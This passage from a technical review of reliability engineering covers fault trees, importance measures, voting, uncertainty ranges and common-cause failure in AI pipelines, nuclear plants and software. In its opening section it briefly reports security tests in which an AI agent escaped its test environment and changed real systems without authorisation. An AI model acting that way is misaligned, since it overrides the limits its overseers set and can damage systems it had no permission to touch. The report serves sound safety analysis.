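Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an FMEA that sorts AI failures into four levels. Much of it concerns AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools.

| Level | Where the failure lies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or the software around it | Wrong prediction, drift, overconfidence |
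| 2. Operational loop | The agent's routine for checking its work and stopping | Skipped check, endless retries, late request for help |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions, compared with what it has permission to do | Unauthorised change to a real system |
| 4. Network and governance | Connections among several agents, and the arrangements for overseeing them | Facts lost in handovers, weak oversight |

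One incident can involve every level. Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which an agent found a route out of its test environment, went beyond the intended limits, affected real systems without authorisation and exposed weak supervision.

Most failures of the invented chain's detectors belong to level 1, because the detectors only classify data and take no action. The proposal's worksheet has rows for drift and overconfidence, with warning signs and remedies for each. It has no row for triggering conditions, although its row on models that fail after small changes to their input covers a similar problem.

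Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that makes a good test of their scheme. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no individual part appears to have failed.

After the event, the four levels help sort out what went wrong. The retrieval problem belongs to level 1, the missing check to level 2 and the poor control of documents to level 4. The worksheet may not have led an analyst to the problem beforehand. Its row on unsupported statements lists missing citations and contradictions between sources as warning signs. The old procedure is a real document, so it would pass a citation check, and a contradiction would show up only if the new procedure were also available. The drift row covers changes to document collections, but its warning signs are shifts in the data and rising errors, and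 one outdated page might cause neither.

How the analysts define each part's job matters more. If they define the search tool's job as returning the procedure now in force, rather than just a relevant one, then returning an outdated procedure counts as a failure and gets its own row. STPA leads to the problem more directly, because analysts have to list the circumstances in which giving a procedure would be unsafe. One obvious entry is that a newer procedure has replaced it, and the analysts then need to find out whether the assistant can detect this.

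### Drafting the analyses with language models

These analyses take a lot of expert time, which is an obvious reason to have language models draft them. Younus and colleagues report that AI can automate parts of FMEA, such as classifying and ranking failures, but often doesn't make its reasoning clear.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, used language models to draft fault trees. Experts wrote trees for three situations by hand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then used these as examples to draft the rest of a set of 126 trees, which averaged 140 nodes each. Experts reviewed the drafts before use, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how reliable the drafts were.

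The test measured a different skill, using a finished tree to find faults by questioning a simulated user. The user gave vague answers and changed its account partway through, and a typical case took about 41 turns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every fault in 53.76 per cent of the 3,130 cases. It dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better. The score is weak evidence of how well models draft trees, because they were given a correct one at the start.

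A direct test would have models analyse systems for which experts had already written trees, then count the minimal cut sets that the models left out or invented. Omissions are the greater worry, because a missing branch is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one. Until someone has done such a test, it is safer for people to write their own list of failures before they read the model's, so that the model's draft can add to their list without limiting what they look for.

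## Calculating the chain's reliability from its parts

The minimal cut sets of the invented chain show how it can fail but not how often. To find out whether the chain meets its target of 0.01, an analyst has to assign each part a probability of failure and combine these probabilities. The figures are again illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, which real parts often do not.

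### Three arrangements

Engineers often draw a chain as a reliability block diagram. Each part is a block, and the chain works if an unbroken path of working blocks leads from one end to the other. Parts in series lie on the same path, and parts in parallel lie on separate branches. With R for a part's reliability and q for its probability of failure (so q = 1 − R), the formulas are:

- Series: R = R1 × R2 × … × Rn
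- Parallel: q = q1 × q2 × … × qn

A k-out-of-n arrangement works as long as at least k of its n parts work. If all the parts have the same reliability R, the chance that exactly i of them work is C(n, i) × R^i × (1 − R)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts from n. The arrangement's reliability is the sum of these chances for i from k to n. For two out of three, this gives 3R²(1 − R) + R³. A series arrangement has k = n, and a parallel arrangement has k = 1.

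For the invented chain, the calculation takes four steps:

1. One channel works if its sensor, link and detector all work: 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9702. It therefore misses a hazard with probability 0.0298.
2. Both channels miss the same hazard with probability 0.0298 × 0.0298 ≈ 0.00089.
3. An alert appears if at least one channel detects the hazard and the computer works: 0.99911 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9981.
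4. The operator responds to 99 per cent of alerts: 0.9981 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9881. The whole chain therefore fails with probability 0.0119.

Adding the failure probabilities of the cut sets gives a quick check. The nine pairs contribute 0.0009, the computer 0.001 and the operator 0.01, for a total of 0.0119. This sum is never lower than the chain's exact failure probability, so it is a safe approximation.

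In 10,000 hazards, the chain would fail about 119 times. The operator would fail to act on an alert about 100 times, the computer would be down 10 times, and both channels would miss the hazard 9 times. Lowering the detectors' probability of failure from 0.02 to 0.01 would therefore reduce the chain's only from 0.0119 to 0.0114. Halving the operator's probability of failure would reduce the chain's to 0.0069, which is within the target.

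### Which parts matter most

The weak point is easy to see in a chain this small, but in a tree with hundreds of events, analysts use importance measures, which rank parts by their effect on the whole system. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines a part's Birnbaum importance as the probability that the system fails if the part has failed, minus the probability that it fails if the part works.

If one detector in the invented chain has failed, only the other channel can raise the alert, and the chain fails with probability 0.0404. If that detector works, the probability is 0.0113. The detector's Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.029. For the operator, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.0019, so the importance is 0.998. A small change in the operator's probability of failure affects the chain about 34 times as much as the same change in one detector's.

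Birnbaum importance does not depend on how often the part itself fails. The shared computer scores 0.989, almost the same as the operator, although it fails a tenth as often. Other measures take the part's own failure rate into account. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes Fussell-Vesely importance as the chance that, given a system failure, the part's failure contributed to it. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the system's probability of failure rises if the part is certain to fail. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which it falls if the part never fails.

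| Part | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.029 | 5% | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| Shared computer | 0.989 | 8% | 84 | 1.09 |
| Operator | 0.998 | 84% | 84 | 6.3 |

The computer and the operator have the same risk achievement worth, because the chain always fails without either of them, but their risk reduction worths differ greatly. Improving the computer would hardly help, but neglecting it could be disastrous. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Davis, Denning and Saltos recommended using risk reduction worth to choose what to improve and risk achievement worth to choose what to keep in good order. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth are the measures commonly used, and an expert panel makes the final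 decision about which equipment needs special treatment.

These rankings depend on the calculation's assumptions. If both channels always missed the same hazards, the chain would fail with probability 0.040, the channels would account for about three-quarters of the failures, and the operator's share would drop to a quarter. An analyst who wrongly assumed the channels failed independently would then spend money on the wrong part.

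Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, estimated something close to Fussell-Vesely importance by experiment, without a fault tree. They studied a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles in which one neural network detects objects near the track and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. They added effects such as fog, blur and noise to the images and compared each module's output with its output on the clean image. Whenever at least one output changed, they recorded which modules were affected. The object detector had the highest importance score under every effect they reported. In fog it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier.

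The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves. By the method's definition, the scores for each effect should add up to one, but the reported totals range from about 0.1 to 1.05. A changed output may also be correct if the module was wrong on the clean image.

### Voting

If the designers required both detectors to agree before the computer raised an alert, the chance that the channels miss a hazard would rise from 0.00089 to 0.059. A common compromise is to add a third channel and require any two to agree.

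False alarms change in the opposite direction. The channels' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a flock of birds may look like an aircraft to more than one channel. If they were independent, and each channel made about 32 false reports a year like the earlier detector that judges the scene once a second, two channels would wrongly agree in the same second only once in more than 30,000 years. The table is based on the assumption that one false report in 100 comes from something that fools every channel at once.

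| Rule | Channels miss a hazard | Whole chain fails | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 0.00089 | 0.0119 | About 63 |
| Both of two channels | 0.059 | 0.069 | About 0.3 |
| Any two of three channels | 0.0026 | 0.0136 | About 0.3 |

Requiring two of three channels to agree removes nearly all the false alarms and misses far fewer hazards than requiring both of two, but it needs a third sensor, link and detector. Its failure probability of 0.0026 is also slightly above the channels' failure budget of 0.002.

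An alert is much more believable when two channels agree. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a confirming check multiplies the odds that a report is true by the rate at which the check confirms true reports, divided by the rate at which it confirms false ones. If hazards occur once in ten years, one channel produces about 320 false reports for each real one. A second channel that confirms 97 per cent of the real reports and 1 per cent of the false ones multiplies the odds by 97, so about one agreed report in four would be real. The rule holds only if the second channel's errors are independent of the first's, both for real hazards and for false reports.

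Requiring both channels to agree could be worth the extra missed hazards if frequent false alarms make the operator less likely to respond. The either-channel chain would fail as often as the both-must-agree chain if false alarms raised the operator's probability of failure from 0.01 to about 0.067. Whether they would depends on human behavior, which the voting formulas do not model.

### Ranges instead of single figures

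The chain's estimated failure probability of 0.0119 is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. The sensor's figure might come from years of maintenance records, while the operator's might come from a handful of exercises. Suppose the analyst's best estimate for the operator remains 0.01, but with a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between a third of that and three times as much. The chain's failure probability then ranges from 0.005 to 0.032. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratio terms, the chain has only about a 38 per cent chance of meeting its target of 0.01.

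Uncertainty about the detectors matters much less. Varying both between 0.01 and 0.04 changes the chain's figure only from 0.0114 to 0.0134. Additional exercises with operators would therefore narrow the range far more than additional test images.

When several inputs are uncertain, analysts usually run a simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the chain's probability of failure, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a range for that probability.

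If the miss rates for both detectors come from the same test, an error in the test affects both, so the simulation should draw one value and use it for both. Suppose the true miss rate is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.035, which averages 0.02. Squaring that average gives a 0.0004 probability that both detectors miss a hazard, while averaging the two squares gives 0.000625, which is 56% higher.

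The width of an uncertainty range can change a conclusion. Pan and colleagues analysed reports of disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2 per cent a month. The Poisson model, the usual statistical model for counts, gave this trend a standard error of 0.011, which made the improvement look weak but plausible. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. The improvements at Cruise, at about 7 per cent a month, and Pony AI, at about 14 per cent, were still distinguishable from zero after the same correction.

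The failure probability also needs a range to allow for dependence between parts, and the effect of assuming independence depends on whether the parts are in series or in parallel. Aksu's bounds show that five parts in series, each with a reliability of 0.99, fail with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, however their failures are related. Independence gives 0.049, close to the worst case. For two channels in parallel, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from zero to 0.0298. Independence gives 0.00089, so the true figure could be more than 30 times higher. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the general result that a tendency to fail together makes a system more reliable if it needs every part and less reliable if it needs only one.

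If nothing is known about how the equipment's failures are related, the hypothetical chain's probability of failure can be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.041. The operator's 0.01 applies only when an alert appears, so it always adds to the equipment's failures. The upper end may be realistic when redundant parts are copies of one model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) covers 18,000 test missions with a handover between two AI agents. Two instances of one model failed together on 90.0 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Engineers can correct for shared causes of failure if they can estimate how often those causes occur.

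### Where block diagrams and static trees break down

In an ordinary, static fault tree, each event has either happened or not, and only the combination of events matters. A learned model's insufficient performance can be a basic event in such a tree, as in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), but time is much harder to include.

Whether a chain fails can depend on the order in which its parts fail. Suppose the invented chain has a standby computer and a switch that activates it. The chain stops if the switch breaks before the main computer fails, but keeps running if the switch breaks after the changeover. A static AND gate counts both sequences, so it doubles the true probability if the two parts are equally likely to break. Dynamic fault trees have gates that account for order. In *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019),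 one such gate fails only if its left input fails before its right. These trees can be hard to solve with formulas, and ordinary simulation would almost never reach a failure, so the paper's method steers the simulation towards states close to failure.

Repair and testing also change the result. Two links like the one in the earlier example would each break unnoticed once in 100,000 hours and, with a yearly test, be down about 4.4 per cent of the time. A static tree gives 0.044 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0019 as the chance that both are down. But if technicians test both on the same day, both are most likely to be down just before the next test. The average chance is then about (λT)²/3, not (λT)²/4, where λ is breakdowns per hour and T is the hours between tests. This gives roughly 0.0026. Testing the second link six months after the first lowers it to about 0.0016, at no extra cost.

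Parts can also be out of service for testing or maintenance. An NRC study of a reactor protection system estimates the chance of this at 0.016 for one of its water-level channels. If each of the invented chain's two channels were out that often, but never at the same time, the chance of missing a hazard would double to 0.0018.

Partial degradation is hard to represent in a tree because each event has only two states. A sensor with a dirty lens still works, but its detector may miss one hazard in ten instead of one in fifty. Analysts can split the event into "clean" and "dirty" branches, but the number of branches grows quickly when several parts can degrade. Aalund and Paglioni (2025), in *Systems Engineering Approach to DfR*, argue that block diagrams do not adequately describe the dependencies in products that combine hardware and software, and recommend adding simulation and more flexible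 models.

State-based models are one alternative. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is moving fast, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. It uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves between the resulting eight states. In each hazardous state, the car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard may resolve itself, as when the car in front speeds up again, and a detected one may still cause an accident. On a fast road away from intersections, a hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average before it causes an accident or the car notices it. A static tree cannot easily represent that delay. In the paper's results, failures of the driving policy, the software that chooses the car's response,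 had the largest effect on safety, much as the operator does in the invented chain.

### Errors that spread from module to module

The four-step calculation treats the detector's 0.02 failure probability as fixed. In practice, a noisy image makes a miss more likely, and the miss may then cause a mistake in the next module. Analysts could use separate failure probabilities for good and bad images, but logs from real systems rarely record which errors had an upstream cause.

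Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, try to infer this from the timing of errors. (Fenglian Pan is not the Pan of the disengagement analysis.) They distinguish primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. Their model gives the error rate of a module at any moment as:

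error rate = own rate + sum over earlier upstream errors of α × exp(−β × time since that error)

A component's own error rate, apart from the effect of upstream errors, is constant. Each upstream error immediately raises the downstream error rate by α, and this increase fades at a speed set by β because new data soon replace the old. If α is zero, errors do not spread downstream.

The first test of the method used artificial data with known answers. Two upstream modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time. The downstream module made 0.5 of its own, and each upstream error triggered an average of 0.3 more errors in it. Its total rate was therefore 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.62, and about a fifth of its errors came from upstream. Testing the module only on good inputs would have given a rate of about 0.5.

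These numbers are difficult to estimate because the record doesn't show what caused each error. For each downstream error, the standard method calculates how likely it is to be primary and how likely each earlier upstream error is to have triggered it. It then updates the rates and repeats. Computing time grows with the square of the number of errors, so Fenglian Pan and colleagues divided the record into shorter windows and ignored any influence from one window to the next. On the longest record, the standard method gave an own rate of 0.481 and triggering strengths of 0.295 and 0.294. Using up to about 100 windows gave similar results in much less time. With 500 windows, the estimated triggering strengths fell to about 0.25 because many errors were in different windows from the errors that triggered them.

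They then ran a driving simulator in which one module detected objects in camera images, another detected them in three-dimensional laser scans, and a third used both results to locate the objects. An error injector made the two detection modules fail at rates based on published tests in bad weather. In fog, for example, each failed with probability 0.60. The researchers ran seven scenarios 30 times each. Four had constant conditions, and in the other three bad weather came and went. Each run lasted 200 seconds, with data recorded 20 times a second. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

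Their model had the lowest average prediction error in all seven scenarios. Its advantage over three standard models was small in constant conditions, but it was clearly better when bad weather came and went. This makes sense, because the standard models describe errors only as a function of time and do not account for the state of the upstream modules. The comparison did not include a simple model with bad weather as an input, which would have been a fairer rival.

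The model also assumes that parallel modules fail independently once the weather is known. This was true by design in the simulator, because the injector made a random draw for each error. On a real road, one white lorry against a bright sky might make both modules fail, whatever the weather. Nobody has yet tested the model on data from cars in use, and such data may be hard to get. Rong Pan and colleagues say the field still lacks a long-term log of errors from working systems that is detailed enough to fit a model of this kind.

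Even with such data, the result would be an error rate per second, while the calculation for the invented chain requires the probability that no alert appears while a hazard is present. A detector that misses a hazard for half a second does no harm if the hazard stays in view for a minute, but the same lapse takes up a quarter of the time if the hazard allows only two seconds. To convert the rate into the probability, an analyst also needs to know how long errors last and how long the chain has to respond.

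## Common-cause failure in equipment and ordinary software

The figure of 0.0119 for the invented chain holds only if a fault in one channel doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. If both links are cables in the same trench, a digger can cut them both at once, and multiplying the two links' failure probabilities doesn't show how often that will happen. Much of the evidence on common-cause failure comes from nuclear plants, whose redundant pumps, valves and generators, like a warning chain, go long periods without a demand.

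### Root causes and coupling factors

A root cause is the reason a part fails. A coupling factor is whatever lets the same cause reach another part. In the trench example, the digger is the root cause and the shared trench is the coupling factor. Engineers can work on either one. Burying the cables deeper makes a cut less likely, while rerouting one cable means a cut stops only one channel.

A failure tends to result from a chain of causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from an NRC handbook in which maintenance staff did not seal a pump's control cabinet properly, a steam leak then filled the room with moisture, and the pump failed because of the high humidity. If the same staff had serviced a second pump in that room in the same way, the leak could have stopped both.

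Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US reactors for the NRC. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) sorted 434 of these events by coupling factor. The examples in the last column come from the invented chain.

| What the parts shared | Events | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
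| Hardware design | 196 | 45% | Both links use a radio that overheats in summer |
| Maintenance schedule, procedure or staff | 137 | 32% | A technician misaligns both sensors on the same morning |
| Environment | 80 | 18% | Lightning damages both links |
| Hardware quality | 14 | 3% | Both links have connectors from a bad batch |
| Operating procedure or staff | 7 | 2% | An operator follows a wrong instruction and switches off both sensors |

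Design probably ranks first partly because redundant parts often have the same design. But almost a third of the events came through maintenance, and buying the second part from another company does little to prevent those if the same technician maintains both.

An analyst starts with the parts that back each other up, notes which coupling factors they share, and groups the ones that could fail together. Grouping is hardest when parts are alike in some ways and different in others. The NRC staff guidance *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* puts redundant parts in one group if analysts use the same failure data for each. Emergency diesel generators from different manufacturers therefore usually stay together, which may overstate the risk. If a backup generator is different enough to need its own failure data, it is left out of the group. This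 may understate the risk, because the same people may maintain all the generators.

Overlapping groups can also lead the analyst to count one shared failure several times. One plant's model had seven overlapping groups of generators where the guidance calls for one. But grouping by whole machines can miss parts the machines have in common. At one reactor in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which had different drives so that one fault would not stop both.

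In the invented chain, the sensors form one common-cause group and the links form another. The computer needs no group because there is only one, and the fault tree already shows that its failure stops the whole chain.

### The beta factor model

The simplest way to put a number on shared failures is to split each part's probability of failure, Q, into two portions. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the part's failures that also take out its redundant partners:

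- Shared failures: β × Q
- The part's own failures: (1 − β) × Q

Two parts in parallel both fail if a shared failure occurs or if each fails by itself. The probability is therefore approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Each link in the invented chain has a Q of 0.005. With an illustrative β of 0.2, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.000016, or about 0.00102. Independence gave 0.000025, about a fortieth of that. The chain's calculation now runs as follows:

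1. With probability 0.001, one event disables both links, and both channels miss the hazard.
2. Otherwise, each channel works with probability 0.995 × 0.996 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9712. It misses the hazard with probability 0.0288, and both miss it with probability 0.0288² ≈ 0.0008.
3. Both channels therefore miss the hazard with probability of about 0.0018, twice the earlier figure.
4. With the computer and the operator included, the chain works with probability 0.9982 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9872 and fails with probability 0.0128.

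The rise from 0.0119 to 0.0128 looks modest because the operator accounts for most of the failures. The equipment's own probability of failure rises by about half, from 0.0019 to 0.0028. The two channels have also used nearly all of their 0.002 budget. If the sensors had a β of 0.2 as well, the channels' probability of failure would rise to 0.0028 and the chain's to 0.0137.

A third cable in the same trench would reduce the chance of losing every link only from 0.00102 to 0.00100, because the shared term would not change. Lowering β to 0.1 instead, perhaps by moving one cable, would nearly halve that chance.

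*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts include a shared failure in a fault tree. They replace the event "link 1 fails" with an OR gate over two events, the link's own failure and the shared failure, and do the same for link 2. The same shared event appears under both gates. The invented chain then has eleven minimal cut sets instead of ten. The new one contains only the shared failure, which can therefore fail the chain by itself, as the loss of the computer can.

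Shared causes matter even more once something has broken. Suppose a technician finds link 1 dead and doesn't know why. If the links failed independently, the chance that link 2 is also dead would still be 0.005. With a β of 0.2 it is about 0.2, since one in five link failures takes out both. Until someone checks link 2, the chain's probability of failure is about 0.23. If link 2 passes a test, the figure drops to 0.036. Bäckström and colleagues' risk-monitoring software lets users record such a test and lowers the estimate once the related parts have passed.

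### The alpha factor model

One β is enough for a pair. With three or more parts it is too crude, because an analyst who uses it has to treat every shared failure as a loss of the whole group. Real events often disable two parts out of three. The alpha factor model, which the NRC uses in its plant risk models, has a separate fraction for each size of event:

α_k = events in which exactly k parts failed ÷ all failure events

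In one example, Ma and colleagues counted 184 failures of diesel generators to start, four of which were common-cause events. Treating all the generators as pairs gives α₂ = 4 ÷ 184 ≈ 0.022 and α₁ ≈ 0.978.

These are fractions of events, so they need converting into probabilities for parts. An event of size k breaks k parts. Of all the broken parts, the share broken in events of that size is therefore k × α_k ÷ α_t, where α_t is α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m for a group of m parts. Each part belongs to C(m − 1, k − 1) different sets of k parts, and the model divides the share equally among them. The probability that one particular set of k parts fails together is then

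Q_k = [k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k ÷ α_t) × Q

In the generator data, 180 events broke one generator each and four broke two, for a total of 188 broken generators. Shared events broke eight of the 188, so the equivalent β is 0.043 if technicians test both generators at once. If they test them at different times, β equals α₂, or 0.022, because there are then two chances to detect a shared fault, and the same four events imply a lower probability.

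A hypothetical record for groups of three links shows how the alpha and beta models differ. Of 100 failure events, 90 break one link, six break two and four break all three. Shared events account for 24 of the 114 broken links, so β is 0.21. If any one link is enough, the group fails only when all three do. The probability of that is 0.0005 under the alpha model and 0.0011 under the beta model. If two links must work, the probability of failure is 0.0014 under the alpha model and still 0.0011 under the beta model. The beta model is therefore too pessimistic for the first arrangement and too optimistic for the second, and a designer using it would wrongly conclude that the two are about equally reliable.

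Both models, in their standard forms, require all the parts in a group to have the same probability of failure. A cable backed up by a radio link does not meet this requirement, so analysts have to either treat the two as alike or estimate the probability of a shared failure directly.

### What the nuclear records show

Nuclear plants report failures to an industry body and to the NRC, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the reports for common-cause events. They give each event one of 16 cause codes, such as a design error, inadequate maintenance or extreme environmental stress, and one of 11 coupling factors. The cause codes fall into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other.

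*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for each cause, using data from 2006 to 2020. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that have to start, α₂ is 0.0107 overall, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. Among failures with environmental causes, α₂ is 0.0347, or about one in 29. It is 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0152 for design causes.

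Three of the five causes have fractions above the overall figure. Each fraction has its own denominator, and the overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures from each cause. Environmental causes have a high fraction but account for few failures, so they barely raise the average.

The cause matters when the NRC judges a particular incident. If debris clogged a pump, the chance that its partner is also clogged is a better guide than an average over all causes, including worn bearings. But splitting the data by cause leaves very little in each group. Of the 184 generator failures, only seven had an environmental cause, and none of those was a common-cause failure. An estimate from those seven alone would be that environmental causes never disable two generators together, which is hard to believe. Analysts therefore start from a prior estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment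 and adjust it using the generators' record. With so few events, the result depends mostly on the prior.

Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute and for the reactor maker Westinghouse, object to the estimates by cause for several reasons. Coders may enter only one cause per event, although most failures have several, and they have coded the same failure differently in different records. In one case, they attributed the shared event to construction or installation but the two individual failures to a bad procedure. About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, so the plausible upper limit is more than 20 times the middle estimate. For 5 per cent of them, the error factor is above 10,000.

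Wishart and colleagues' best point concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's cooling-water intake. The α₂ for such stress is 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that these failures aren't random, because the event that disables the pumps may also create the need for them. They would model the failures as a consequence of that event. The same reasoning applies to a warning chain. If the hazard is a fire that can burn through both cables, a β estimated from ordinary days is the wrong one to use.

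The NRC's contractors have accepted part of this. Ma and colleagues now recommend estimates by component type over estimates by cause. The prior figures for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent below the general ones, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher. Because the figures vary this much among nuclear plant components, analysts should not apply a nuclear α or β to a radio link without a reason.

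Another difficulty is that the events are running out:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Events that disabled the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The fall in common-cause failures is good for the plants, but it makes α harder to estimate. By the usual statistics for rare events, two complete failures in four years are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 every four years. The fall does not show that α fell, because α is a ratio and single failures may have become rarer too. The laboratory uses a rolling 15-year window, so each update drops early years, which had more failures. Ma and colleagues say that the field may need a new method.

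### Digital equipment and shared defects

Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of common-cause failure in digital systems. An internal one affects the redundant channels of one system, as when two controllers run the same program and both crash. An external one spreads from a digital failure to other equipment, perhaps in several systems. If the invented chain's computer also controlled the building's sprinklers and door locks, the alert, the sprinklers and the locks would all fail when it stopped.

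A β or α factor suits the internal kind of common-cause failure. For the external kind, the analyst should include the dependence in the fault tree, since the wiring diagram already shows what depends on the computer and only the computer's failure frequency needs to be estimated. Shared networks and power supplies should be treated the same way.

Software doesn't wear out. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, describe an internal software failure as a hidden defect plus a trigger, an operating condition that activates the defect. Two channels fail together if they share the defect and are exposed to the trigger at the same time. Putting them in separate rooms doesn't help prevent this unless it changes their inputs.

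The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed after the same software defect shut down both of its guidance units. According to the inquiry board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units were identical and ran identical software, with one serving as a backup for the other. The code came from the Ariane 4, which climbed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number describing sideways motion grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so β was 1 for this defect and trigger. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

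Nobody has enough such events to estimate β for software in general, so Shorthill and colleagues used expert scoring. They assessed a reactor trip system, which shuts down a reactor, with eight identical processors in four divisions. They scored it on eight features, including how varied its software was, how similar its inputs were and how well engineers had tested it. For a failure of all eight processors, β came to 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Another 0.568 of software failures would affect both processors in one division, which read the same sensors. The remaining 0.003 would affect a single processor.

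These numbers are judgements. Shorthill and colleagues assumed that the processors had identical software and rescaled the scoring table so that β could reach 0.999 for software, compared with 0.3 for hardware. These choices more or less guaranteed a high estimate. Erring high is still sensible, because identical programs given identical inputs will normally do the same thing.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

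When copies of one program fail together, one remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification and choose the output by a vote among their results. Computer scientists call this N-version programming. Early estimates of its benefits assumed that programmers who work separately make independent mistakes, so that multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives the probability that they all fail together.

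Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. The program checked data representing radar reflections against a list of mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

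Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed about seven times in 10,000 tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.4 under independence.

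Voting still helped. In a follow-up calculation, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote among three versions failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, so a safety case based on independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result, and some of their objections are reasonable. The programmers were students, the problem was small, everyone wrote in Pascal, and 200 random tests are a light acceptance check for safety software. Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered the approach at UCLA, also argued that the experiment had not followed the method's rules for specifying and developing the versions.

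In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that supporters' experiments had also used students, with fewer versions and far fewer tests. They added that they had never claimed voting was useless, only that nobody could assume independence when calculating its reliability. The reply seems right on that narrow question, insofar as one clear counterexample is enough to defeat a general assumption. The objections do count against applying the factor of 30 to an aircraft maker's software, where it could be smaller or larger. NASA later sponsored an experiment with 20 programs from four universities, and Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) again found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

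### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, how separately written versions of a program could fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. In the missile-defence problem, for instance, any programmer could easily forget the special case of three points in a straight line.

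Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, and each defeats a program with probability 0.2. The other inputs never cause a failure.

- One program fails: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- Two programs fail together: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004
- The independent figure: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

The two programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, although their authors never spoke to each other. If one program fails, the input must have been a hard one, so the other fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02. Adding a third program would reduce the probability that all of them fail only fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.0008.

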